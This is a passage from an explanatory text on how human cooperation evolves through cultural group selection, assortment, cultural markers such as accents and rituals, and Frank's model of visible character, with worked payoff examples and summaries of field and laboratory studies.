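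A high r is also not enough if people compare themselves only with their neighbours, because defectors still do better within each village, as in the earlier example of two uneven groups. The difference between villages helps cooperation spread only if the more cooperative village grows faster, attracts migrants or is imitated elsewhere. That village may also absorb the people of failed villages. According to MindBlog's *Prosociality in large human groups more* (2009), frequent absorption would keep neighbouring groups genetically similar while still letting the successful groups' culture spread, so selection on culture could be powerful where genetic selection between groups is weakest.

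### Cultural and genetic differences between countries

In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. For culture they used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. The average F_ST was about 0.08 for culture and about 0.005 for genes. If people helped all their compatriots and nobody else, b would have to be 12.5 times c for helping to spread at the cultural value, and 200 times c at the genetic value. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* recommends a similar calculation, comparing the ratio of individual cost to overall benefit with the relative variation between groups.

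The comparison shows that groups differ more in culture than in genes, which gives selection between groups more variation to act on. It doesn't show that such selection took place, and a ratio of 12.5 is still hard to reach. Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* (2009) quotes Bell and colleagues as saying that they had probably underestimated cultural variation. But the survey covers a wide range of attitudes and records what people say, so its average need not match the r of any particular habit of helping. The result also depends on which groups are compared. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in answers lies between ethnic groups within a country, much less than between countries. Some of the difference between countries may therefore come from national schools and laws, which most past human societies did not have.

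### Herders in northern Kenya

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), Handley and Mathew studied societies without such central institutions. They questioned 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. These peoples compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid each other's cattle.

Participants agreed or disagreed with 49 statements about how people should behave. Ten concerned cooperation, and the others covered crime and punishment, raiding, family life and customs that mark group membership. If 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another agree with a statement, and the samples are the same size, F_ST is 0.17. The average F_ST across all the statements ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people or between Turkana territories, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between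 peoples.

The participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. The stranger belonged to the same clan, a different clan in the same ethnic group, or a different ethnic group, and each participant heard only one version. Participants approved of cooperation less often when the stranger's group was culturally more distant. In the statistical model, the probability of approval fell by nearly half as F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

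Cultural difference and geographical distance were correlated at 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew respond that differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best and were less correlated with distance, at 0.63.

A more serious limit is how they assigned cultural distances. They gave nearly all participants who judged a story about another people the same value, the average over all pairs of peoples. The result therefore depends heavily on the contrast between a participant's own people and outsiders, and provides little evidence on whether approval falls steadily as peoples become more different. In the one pair with its own value, the Rendille approved of cooperating with the Samburu more than with another Rendille clan, although the Samburu are culturally further from them. The Rendille are a small people and depend on good relations with their stronger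 neighbours.

The study is observational and measures what people approve of. It is good evidence that norms of cooperation tend to stop at cultural boundaries, but it can't show that cultural similarity causes people to help.

### Generous and stingy camps among the Hadza

For *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers* (2012), Coren Apicella and colleagues visited 205 Hadza in 17 camps in Tanzania. They asked them whom they would like to live with next and to whom they would give honey, and had them play a pot game with honey sticks. Contributions varied more between camps, and less within them, than expected by chance. People who named each other as companions also tended to contribute similar amounts.

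This pattern could arise because generous people choose each other, because companions influence each other, or because a camp's circumstances affect everyone in it. Kristopher Smith, Apicella and colleagues followed this up in 2018 with data from four years between 2010 and 2016. The camps differed in generosity every year, even though people often moved between them. An individual's contribution in one year poorly predicted their contribution in another, and the best predictor was how much their current campmates gave.

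These findings fit the village example, since people who move seem to take up the local level of generosity. They are evidence against the view that fixed cooperators and defectors sort themselves into camps. Local conditions could still explain part of the similarity within camps, because nobody assigned people to camps at random. If newcomers to a generous camp do become generous, models in which individuals keep one strategy for life describe the Hadza poorly, even where they give the right r.

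### Competition between groups or individual benefit?

Handley and Mathew see their results as support for cultural group selection, in which groups with different norms compete and the norms of the successful groups spread. They compare two norms against stealing livestock. One protects anyone who follows the same norm, and the other protects only relatives. The first protects more people, so groups with it should grow at the expense of groups with the second. A single person cannot easily switch norms, because breaking a local norm brings penalties. Turkana warriors who show cowardice in a raid, for example, face beatings and fines from men of their own age group.

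Penalties like these are also the basis of the main objection. In a comment at Cognition and Culture on Bell and colleagues' paper, Nicolas Baumard pointed out that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had shown how organised punishment and reward can produce large-scale cooperation among selfish individuals. He asked why group selection was needed as well.

The usual reply is that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, including harmful ones. Punishment explains why people obey their group's rules but not why the group has those rules. Those who explain the rules by individual benefit answer that people promote rules they expect to gain from, and that leaders are especially well placed to do so. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) doubt that any such alternative can be a complete explanation if culturally transmitted rules organise cooperation.

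Handley and Mathew's best argument is about raiding. In one Turkana area, cattle raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, yet the norms still encourage raids on other peoples while forbidding them against nearly a million fellow Turkana. Competition between groups would produce this pattern, whereas rules designed for everyone's benefit should also forbid raids on neighbours. But successful raiders take livestock and pasture, so some individuals may benefit enough to defend the norm. The friendship between the Rendille and the Samburu suggests that people also shape some norms deliberately.

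Handley and Mathew regard a study of business firms as the most direct support for their account, because it showed that more competition between firms caused more cooperation within them. But the study did not measure cultural differences, and employees may respond to competition without any norm spreading from one firm to another. To decide between the accounts, researchers would have to follow norms over time and see whether they spread because the groups that held them grew, absorbed other groups and were imitated, or because individuals argued for them within their own groups.

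Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, warn that F_ST has the role of r in Hamilton's rule only if the costs and benefits of helping are additive. When people do best by doing different things, variety within a group is useful, and more variation between groups can hold back a behaviour that would benefit the groups. Cultural distance also does not always predict hostility, because groups that trade, or help each other through local disasters, may develop norms of generosity towards outsiders.

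### Helping only one's own group

Cooperation limited to one's own group can evolve without competition between groups. *Strategy assortativity and the evolution of parochialism* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri, 2024) assumes that everyone belongs to a fixed cultural group that others can identify. A strategy specifies which groups a person helps. In a fraction r of meetings, people meet someone with exactly the same strategy, whatever that person's group, and the other meetings are random. People with the same strategy might meet more often if those who want to help everyone gather at a charity, while those who want to help only fellow believers gather at their place of worship.

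Universal helpers always lose in this model. Suppose two groups are equally large, r is 0.4 and everybody helps everybody, so each person earns 2 per meeting. A few members of one group then start helping only their own. In assorted meetings they meet each other and still earn 2. In random meetings they still receive 3 but give up 1 only half the time, so they earn 2.5. Their average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.3. A higher r shrinks this advantage, but it remains as long as some meetings are random.

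The remaining contest is between parochialists, who help only their own group, and egoists, who help nobody. Write β for a group's share of the population. A parochialist gains b − c from assorted meetings, and in random ones it pays c with probability β. Both types receive the same help in random meetings, because that depends only on the group they belong to. Parochialism therefore wins if r(b − c) > (1 − r)βc, or

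r > βc / [b − (1 − β)c].

| Group's share of the population | Index r needed when b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.09 |

With only one group, the threshold is the usual c/b. Small groups need less assortment because their members seldom meet one another by chance, so they seldom help someone with a different strategy.

Group sizes can therefore strongly affect cooperation. At r = 0.25, two equal groups both become parochial, and people help in 62.5 per cent of encounters. If one group has 80 per cent of the population, only the minority cooperates, and people help in 8 per cent of encounters. At r = 0.4, both groups are parochial whether their sizes are equal or unequal, and people help more often in the unequal groups (81 per cent of encounters against 70) because random partners are more often from the same group.

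Universal helpers lose because the model matches people by their whole strategy, so parochialists can refuse outsiders and still meet other parochialists, who help them. Bilancini and colleagues note that universal cooperation is possible if people are instead matched by what they do, since those who refuse to help then tend to meet others who refuse. The model also holds r constant even when a strategy is rare, which favours the first parochialists in a population of egoists, as it favoured the first cooperators in simpler models.

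Matching by action can still divide a society along cultural lines if people dislike dealing with the other group. In *The Interplay of Cultural Aversion and Assortativity for the Emergence of Cooperation* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu, 2016), each person either helps everyone or helps no one, and loses d whenever their partner comes from the other culture. People can then meet fewer outsiders by acting like the rest of their group. A state in which one group always helps and the other never does is stable if rd is greater than the difference between rb and c. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.25, nobody would cooperate without the aversion, but a d above 1 can keep one group cooperating. At r = 0.4, everyone would cooperate without the aversion, but a d above 0.5 can keep one group defecting.

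## Recognition through cultural markers and reading character

People who favour their own culture, or avoid another, need some way to tell who belongs to it. They often use accent, dress or ritual. These markers can predict behaviour because people tend to learn them from the same neighbours who teach them what to share and when to repay a debt. But someone can copy the marker without the behaviour. What such a "cultural falsebeard" gains depends on the game.

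### Why faking doesn't pay in a coordination game

In a coordination game, two people do well if they follow the same rule, whichever rule it is. Suppose a match earns each of them 1.5 and a mismatch earns each of them 1, nearly everyone's marker shows how they behave, and people meet only those with the same marker. Someone who switches markers without changing behaviour then earns about 1 instead of about 1.5, because nearly everyone they now meet follows a different rule.

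| | With an honest marker | With the other group's marker |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game, either rule | 1.5 | 1 |
| Donation game, a defector | 0 | 3 |

Faking backfires in the coordination game, as it does in the stag hunt, because the faker meets only people who follow the other rule. In the donation game, however, faking benefits a defector, who then meets only cooperators.

McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003), in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, conclude from this difference that ethnic markers did not evolve to direct altruism towards members of one's own group. They attribute the opposite view to Nettle and Dunbar (1997), in *Social Markers and the Evolution of Reciprocal Exchange*, among others. They argue instead that markers help people find partners who share their norms.

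Their model has several large groups whose members play a coordination game like the one above. Each person has one of two behaviours and one of two markers, and tends to meet people with the same marker. People copy those who do well, and some move between groups. At the start, markers and behaviour may be unrelated within every group.

Migration creates the first association between marker and behaviour. Suppose 90 per cent of people in one village have behaviour 1 and 90 per cent have marker 1, while in a second village of the same size both figures are 10 per cent. Within each village, marker and behaviour are unrelated. If the villages mix completely, 82 per cent of people with marker 1 also have behaviour 1, because most of them come from the first village. People with a common combination of marker and behaviour now meet others like themselves more often, so they do better and attract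 more imitators, which strengthens the association.

Heavy migration weakens the link between markers and behaviour by making the groups alike. People also break the link when they learn their marker from one person and their behaviour from another. In the simulations, groups with lasting differences in behaviour usually developed different markers unless this mixed learning was too common or people paid too little attention to markers. Markers never came to differ between groups that behaved alike. Groups that behaved differently could end up with different markers even when the same marker was more common in both at the start.

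The model also predicts that markers reveal most about behaviour near the boundaries between groups, where people with different norms often meet. McElreath and colleagues cite data from the Lake Baringo region of Kenya that seem to fit this prediction, but they consider them inadequate to test it.

#### How punishment changes the game

Cooperation can become a coordination problem if people punish those who break the local norm. Suppose that in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, anyone who defects against a cooperator is fined 2. Among cooperators, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Among defectors, who fine nobody, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 1. Everyone does best by following the local custom, and a marker can show which custom that is.

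McElreath and colleagues stress that in such a case the punishment, not the marker, keeps cooperation stable. The size of the fine also affects whether a defector gains by faking the marker. With a fine of 2, a defector who copies the cooperators' marker earns 1, more than the 0 it would earn among other defectors. It would earn even more by cooperating, so defection should not spread among the cooperators. But a committed defector has a reason to stay away only if the fine is above 3.

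### Triangles and circles

Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, tested whether meaningless symbols could acquire this role in the laboratory. They divided populations of ten players into two groups of five. Players chose between two behaviours, A and B. In one group, two players who both chose A earned 41 points each, and two who both chose B earned 21 each. In the other group, these payoffs were reversed. Players whose choices didn't match earned 1 point each.

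The game lasted 80 periods. In each one, players chose a behaviour and a shape, either a triangle or a circle. Then two players, one chosen at random from each group, swapped places. Nobody knew who had moved or which group they were in. Finally, each player asked for either a random partner with the same shape or any random partner from their current group.

When players kept the shapes they had chosen, the shapes gradually came to predict behaviour. Players tended to keep their shape and behaviour together, especially after a success. By the last five periods, 87 per cent asked for a partner with the same shape. In a control version, the experimenters reassigned the shapes at random every period, and requests for a matching partner stayed at about 50 per cent. Average earnings were 27.5 points per period with lasting shapes and 20.8 with random ones.

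Asking for a similar partner was free, so the 50 per cent in the control version could mean either that players were indifferent or that they mildly preferred their own shape. In a second experiment, players therefore paid 1 point whenever they asked for a partner with the same shape and got one.

| Version | Did the shape come to predict behaviour? | Players asking for the same shape in later periods |
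|---|---|---|
| Players could change shape, and the groups had different best choices | Yes | 55–60% |
| Players could change shape, but A and B paid the same in both groups | No, everyone settled on A | 15–25% |
| The groups had different best choices, but players had to keep their first shape | No | 15–25% |

Most players would not pay for a similar partner unless the similarity was informative. For it to be informative, people had to differ in some lasting way that others could not see, and they had to be free to change their marker when their behaviour changed.

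In the second condition, a player who moved to the other group gained by changing both behaviour and shape, so the marker stayed accurate even though players could change it. In a donation game, the same flexibility would let a defector adopt the cooperators' shape. Efferson, Lalive and Fehr argue that cooperation can resemble coordination when several norms are stable, as it does under punishment. Their experiment supports the coordination account of markers but doesn't test whether a marker can keep out defectors.

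### Accents

A marker that keeps out cheats has to be hard to copy. In *The Evolution of Tag-Based Cooperation in Humans*, Cohen (2012) argues that some cultural tags meet this condition and that critics have been too quick to treat them all as easy to copy. Children pick up the accent around them without effort, but adults who move usually keep traces of their old one, so an accent is hard to fake for anyone who didn't grow up with it.

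Some adults do learn to pass for locals, but usually only after long and intensive contact with native speakers. Cohen's argument holds as long as this effort outweighs what a cheat could gain from it. A stranger who hopes to take help and move on cannot spend years learning to speak like a local.

Accents also vary by degrees. In eastern England, for example, there is no sharp boundary between the Norfolk and Suffolk dialects. People could therefore adjust how much they help others by how similar they sound, instead of dividing everyone into insiders and outsiders. They seem to be best at distinguishing accents from near their home. In one study that Cohen describes, British listeners told Belfast, Cambridge and Cardiff accents apart with 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 per cent for American listeners.

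Like the arbitrary tags, accents change over time and would stop protecting cooperators if they never changed or changed too fast. Cohen thinks slow change could avoid both problems, but leaves it to future simulations to find what rate would work.

An accent that is hard for outsiders to learn doesn't exclude defectors who were born locally, because they acquire it as easily as their neighbours do, just as red defectors in the models of arbitrary tags inherit their colour. An accent shows where someone grew up, which predicts cooperation only if something else, such as local norms or punishment, makes people from that place cooperate. Cohen relies partly on tag models such as Axelrod and Hammond's, but in those models cooperators stay together in large part because dispersal is limited.

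#### How well do people detect a fake accent?

For *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024) recorded speakers of seven accents from the UK and Ireland reading short sentences in their own accent and then imitating the others. The researchers picked the most convincing imitations and mixed them with an equal number of genuine recordings. Listeners judged which recordings were fake.

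Of 12,290 answers, 62.4 per cent were correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Native speakers of an accent generally judged it more accurately than outsiders did, most clearly for Dublin, Glasgow and north-east England. In a follow-up with the same title, Goodman and Foley (2025) analysed 28,100 answers from 2,033 people around the world. Listeners who spoke one of the seven accents were right about 64 to 71 per cent of the time, and other listeners about 50 to 57 per cent.

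Suppose locals correctly judge two thirds of genuine speakers and two thirds of fakes, so the hit rate is 2/3 and the false-alarm rate is 1/3. With our usual payoffs and random meeting, people who help only those who sound genuine would have to make up half the population before they could spread. With some assortment, they could spread from very low numbers if r exceeded 0.2, whereas unconditional helpers would need r above one third. Judging accents this well would help cooperators but would be far from enough by itself.

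The recordings lasted only about two seconds, but real conversations give a listener more evidence. Goodman and colleagues mention research on language tests for asylum seekers, in which native Syrians recognised genuine speakers and impostors about 90 to 100 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy, the required share falls from half to about 3 per cent. The imitators in the recordings, though, were volunteers with two attempts at each sentence and nothing to gain, so a practised fraud might do better.

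Goodman and colleagues suggest that listeners in Belfast, Glasgow and Dublin did well because centuries of conflict made it important to recognise outsiders. Speakers of received pronunciation, the standard British accent, did little better than people who spoke none of the seven accents. But native speakers judged only recordings of their own accent, so some of the differences between cities may arise because certain accents are harder to imitate. A test of whether a region's ethnic diversity predicted its listeners' success was inconclusive. The evidence that locals have an advantage is stronger than the evidence for what causes it.

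### Costly rituals

Groups can also deliberately make a marker hard to acquire or keep by requiring painful initiations, long fasts or strict dress codes. These requirements keep out cheats only if cheats expect to gain less from membership than cooperators do.

Suppose a member meets other members 20 times. A cooperator gains 2 each time, for a total of 40. A cheat gains 3 each time, but the others catch and expel it after five meetings, so it gains only 15. If the initiation takes away 20, the cooperator still gains 20 overall and the cheat loses 5. But if nobody caught the cheat, it would gain 60, and any initiation harsh enough to deter it would deter cooperators first. Harsh initiation rituals therefore work best alongside some way of catching cheats, or where cheats are less willing than others to wait for their reward.

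Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) examined 83 communes in nineteenth-century America. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, for example by banning alcohol or restricting contact with outsiders, tended to last longer. Sosis and Bressler found no such relationship among secular communes, which suggests that sacrifice alone is not enough to keep a commune together. However, unusually devoted communities may have both accepted stricter rules and stayed together for reasons other than the rules.

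Cohen notes that researchers generally think costly signals became important only after cooperative groups had formed. The example shows why, since the first few people to undergo an initiation would lose 20 and then find almost no other members to meet.

### Signals that outsiders miss

A marker that everyone can read may also drive people away. In *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (2018), Paul Smaldino, Thomas Flamson and Richard McElreath modelled signals that the intended audience tends to understand and others tend to miss. A joke can work this way if only people with a certain background or opinion see the point. Those listeners recognise the speaker as like-minded, and the rest notice nothing that might offend them.

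Suppose that being recognised by a like-minded partner is worth 3, and annoying anyone else is worth −2. An open signal reaches everybody, while a covert one reaches 60 per cent of like-minded people and nobody else. If half the people someone meets are like-minded, the open signal is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average, and the covert one 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.9. The open signal is better only if more than 62.5 per cent are like-minded. People therefore do better to signal covertly when they have to get along with those who disagree with them, and openly when they can choose their company.

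Covert signals, such as jokes, resemble the secret handshake, but Smaldino and colleagues use them to explain how people with similar tastes and norms find each other. As in other coordination problems, people who pretend to share a taste mostly end up with unsuitable partners. But defectors who learn a joke can use it to exploit cooperators, as they can with any other secret handshake.

### Frank's model of visible character

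Accents and rituals are signs of group membership. The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people can also judge a stranger's character directly. On this view, emotions such as sympathy and guilt lead some people to keep their promises even when they could cheat safely. These emotions show in the face, voice and posture, so others can learn to recognise people who feel them.

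If reading these signs took no effort, cooperators would always choose each other and defectors would die out. Frank assumes that scrutiny takes effort, and uses this to explain why both types persist. In his main example, two cooperators who meet earn 4 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 6 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. This is a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2 in which everyone starts with 2. A cooperator can give up 1 to be sure of finding another cooperator.

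A cooperator who checks earns 4 − 1 = 3. One who accepts a random partner earns 4x on average, where x is the share of cooperators, so checking is worthwhile only when x is below three quarters.

| Share of cooperators | What cooperators do | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Check their partners | 3 | 2 |
| 74% | Check their partners | 3 | 2 |
| 76% | Accept anyone | 3.04 | 5.04 |
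| 90% | Accept anyone | 3.6 | 5.6 |

When cooperators make up less than three quarters of the population, they check their partners, which leaves defectors with each other, and cooperators increase. Above three quarters, cooperators stop checking because they rarely meet a defector, and defectors increase. The population therefore stays near three quarters cooperators. In general, checking is worthwhile while (1 − x)b is greater than its cost, so fewer defectors remain when checking is easier. With b = 3 and a cost of 0.5, cooperators would settle at about 83 per cent.

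The model is a better explanation of how defectors survive than of how cooperators got started. In the model, finding a cooperator takes the same effort however few there are, but if cooperators had to examine candidates one by one, they would need far more effort when they were rare.

Frank's account of where these emotions came from partly fills this gap. According to *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021), Frank proposed that they may first have helped people control their impulses and give up a small reward now for a larger one later, and that other people later learned to read the outward signs. The first readable cooperators would then not have depended on finding each other, because the emotions already benefited them in other ways.

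### Predicting what a stranger will do

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) tested whether people can make such judgements. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour. Each person then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. Players could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the promises.

About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative. Players were right 81 per cent of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57 per cent of the time when they predicted defection. Random predictions of defection would have been right 26 per cent of the time. The results were very unlikely to be due to chance.

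The same figures look less impressive to a cooperator who wants to avoid defectors. By these figures, players expected cooperation from about 89 per cent of those who cooperated, but also from about 60 per cent of those who defected. Someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 76 per cent for the players.

With our usual payoffs, a false-alarm rate of 60 per cent is too high for discriminators to spread when individuals meet at random, whatever their share of the population. With assortment, such judgements would lower the r that rare cooperators need from 0.33 to about 0.25. But the players were judging people who mostly cooperated, so it made sense to be trusting. They might have made fewer such mistakes if they had expected more defectors.

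Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), Joseph Manson, Matthew Gervais and Michelle Kline reported that students predicted defection no better than chance. The students again talked in groups of three, but they did not know that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. People who watched the conversations on video did little better, and crossed arms, leaning back and touching the face or hands did not predict defection. Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay (2016) found that players predicted accurately when they knew about the game before they talked.

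Jan Verplaetse and colleagues (2007) showed people photographs of players. Viewers could tell defectors from cooperators to some extent in photographs taken while the players were making the real decision, but not in neutral portraits or pictures from a practice round. Goodman and colleagues put the success rate for detecting both false cooperative intent and fake laughter at roughly 60 to 70 per cent.

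These results fit the idea that people detect promises, plans or tension about a particular choice. They give less support to Frank's stronger claim that a stranger's lasting character is visible. A cooperator choosing a partner for a single deal may only need to know the partner's intention, but must see the partner at the right time.

### Do greenbeards matter in humans?

A visible sign of cooperative character would work much like a green beard. Gardner and West doubt that greenbeards are important in humans, and they criticise models of human cooperation that rely on them without saying so. There is little reason to think that the same genes, or closely linked ones, produce both a warm smile and a tendency to keep promises. Without that genetic connection, people who smiled warmly but broke their promises would do best, because they would attract cooperation without returning it.

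Frank's 1987 formal model has two behaviours and two signs, which allow four types. Koliofotis points out that the model includes only two of these, cooperators with the cooperators' sign and defectors with the defectors' sign. Adding defectors who look like cooperators would drive cooperation out.

Koliofotis nevertheless defends the idea behind the model under the name "red beard". In this account, natural selection acts on an emotion, such as sympathy, which causes both the cooperative behaviour and the visible sign. A mutation that stops someone from cooperating does so by removing the emotion, and the sign disappears with it. The sign can be reliable without being a burden to produce, because people cannot produce it without the emotion, much as a small animal may be unable to produce a deep call.

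The argument is valid if every change in behaviour must go through the emotion. But people can feel sympathy and still decide not to help, and some can look sympathetic without feeling anything. Either ability would separate the sign from the behaviour again. Koliofotis replies to a similar objection that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms instead of building separate ones, so the parts that produce the behaviour and the sign probably overlap. Such overlap would make separation harder, but not necessarily impossible. Koliofotis also sets aside whether the evidence supports Frank's story. In the conversation experiment, most defectors had looked like cooperators to their partners, which suggests that any link between sign and behaviour is weak.

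Lindenfors (2013), in *The green beards of language*, proposes that language is a human green beard that nobody can fake. People reveal whether they can speak a language when they try to speak it. The trait and its sign are the same thing, so no falsebeard can have one without the other. This is convincing for the cooperation that conversation itself requires, in which both sides benefit from using the same words. But Lindenfors accepts that a shared language doesn't guarantee honesty. For example, a fluent speaker can promise to share a catch and then keep all of it.
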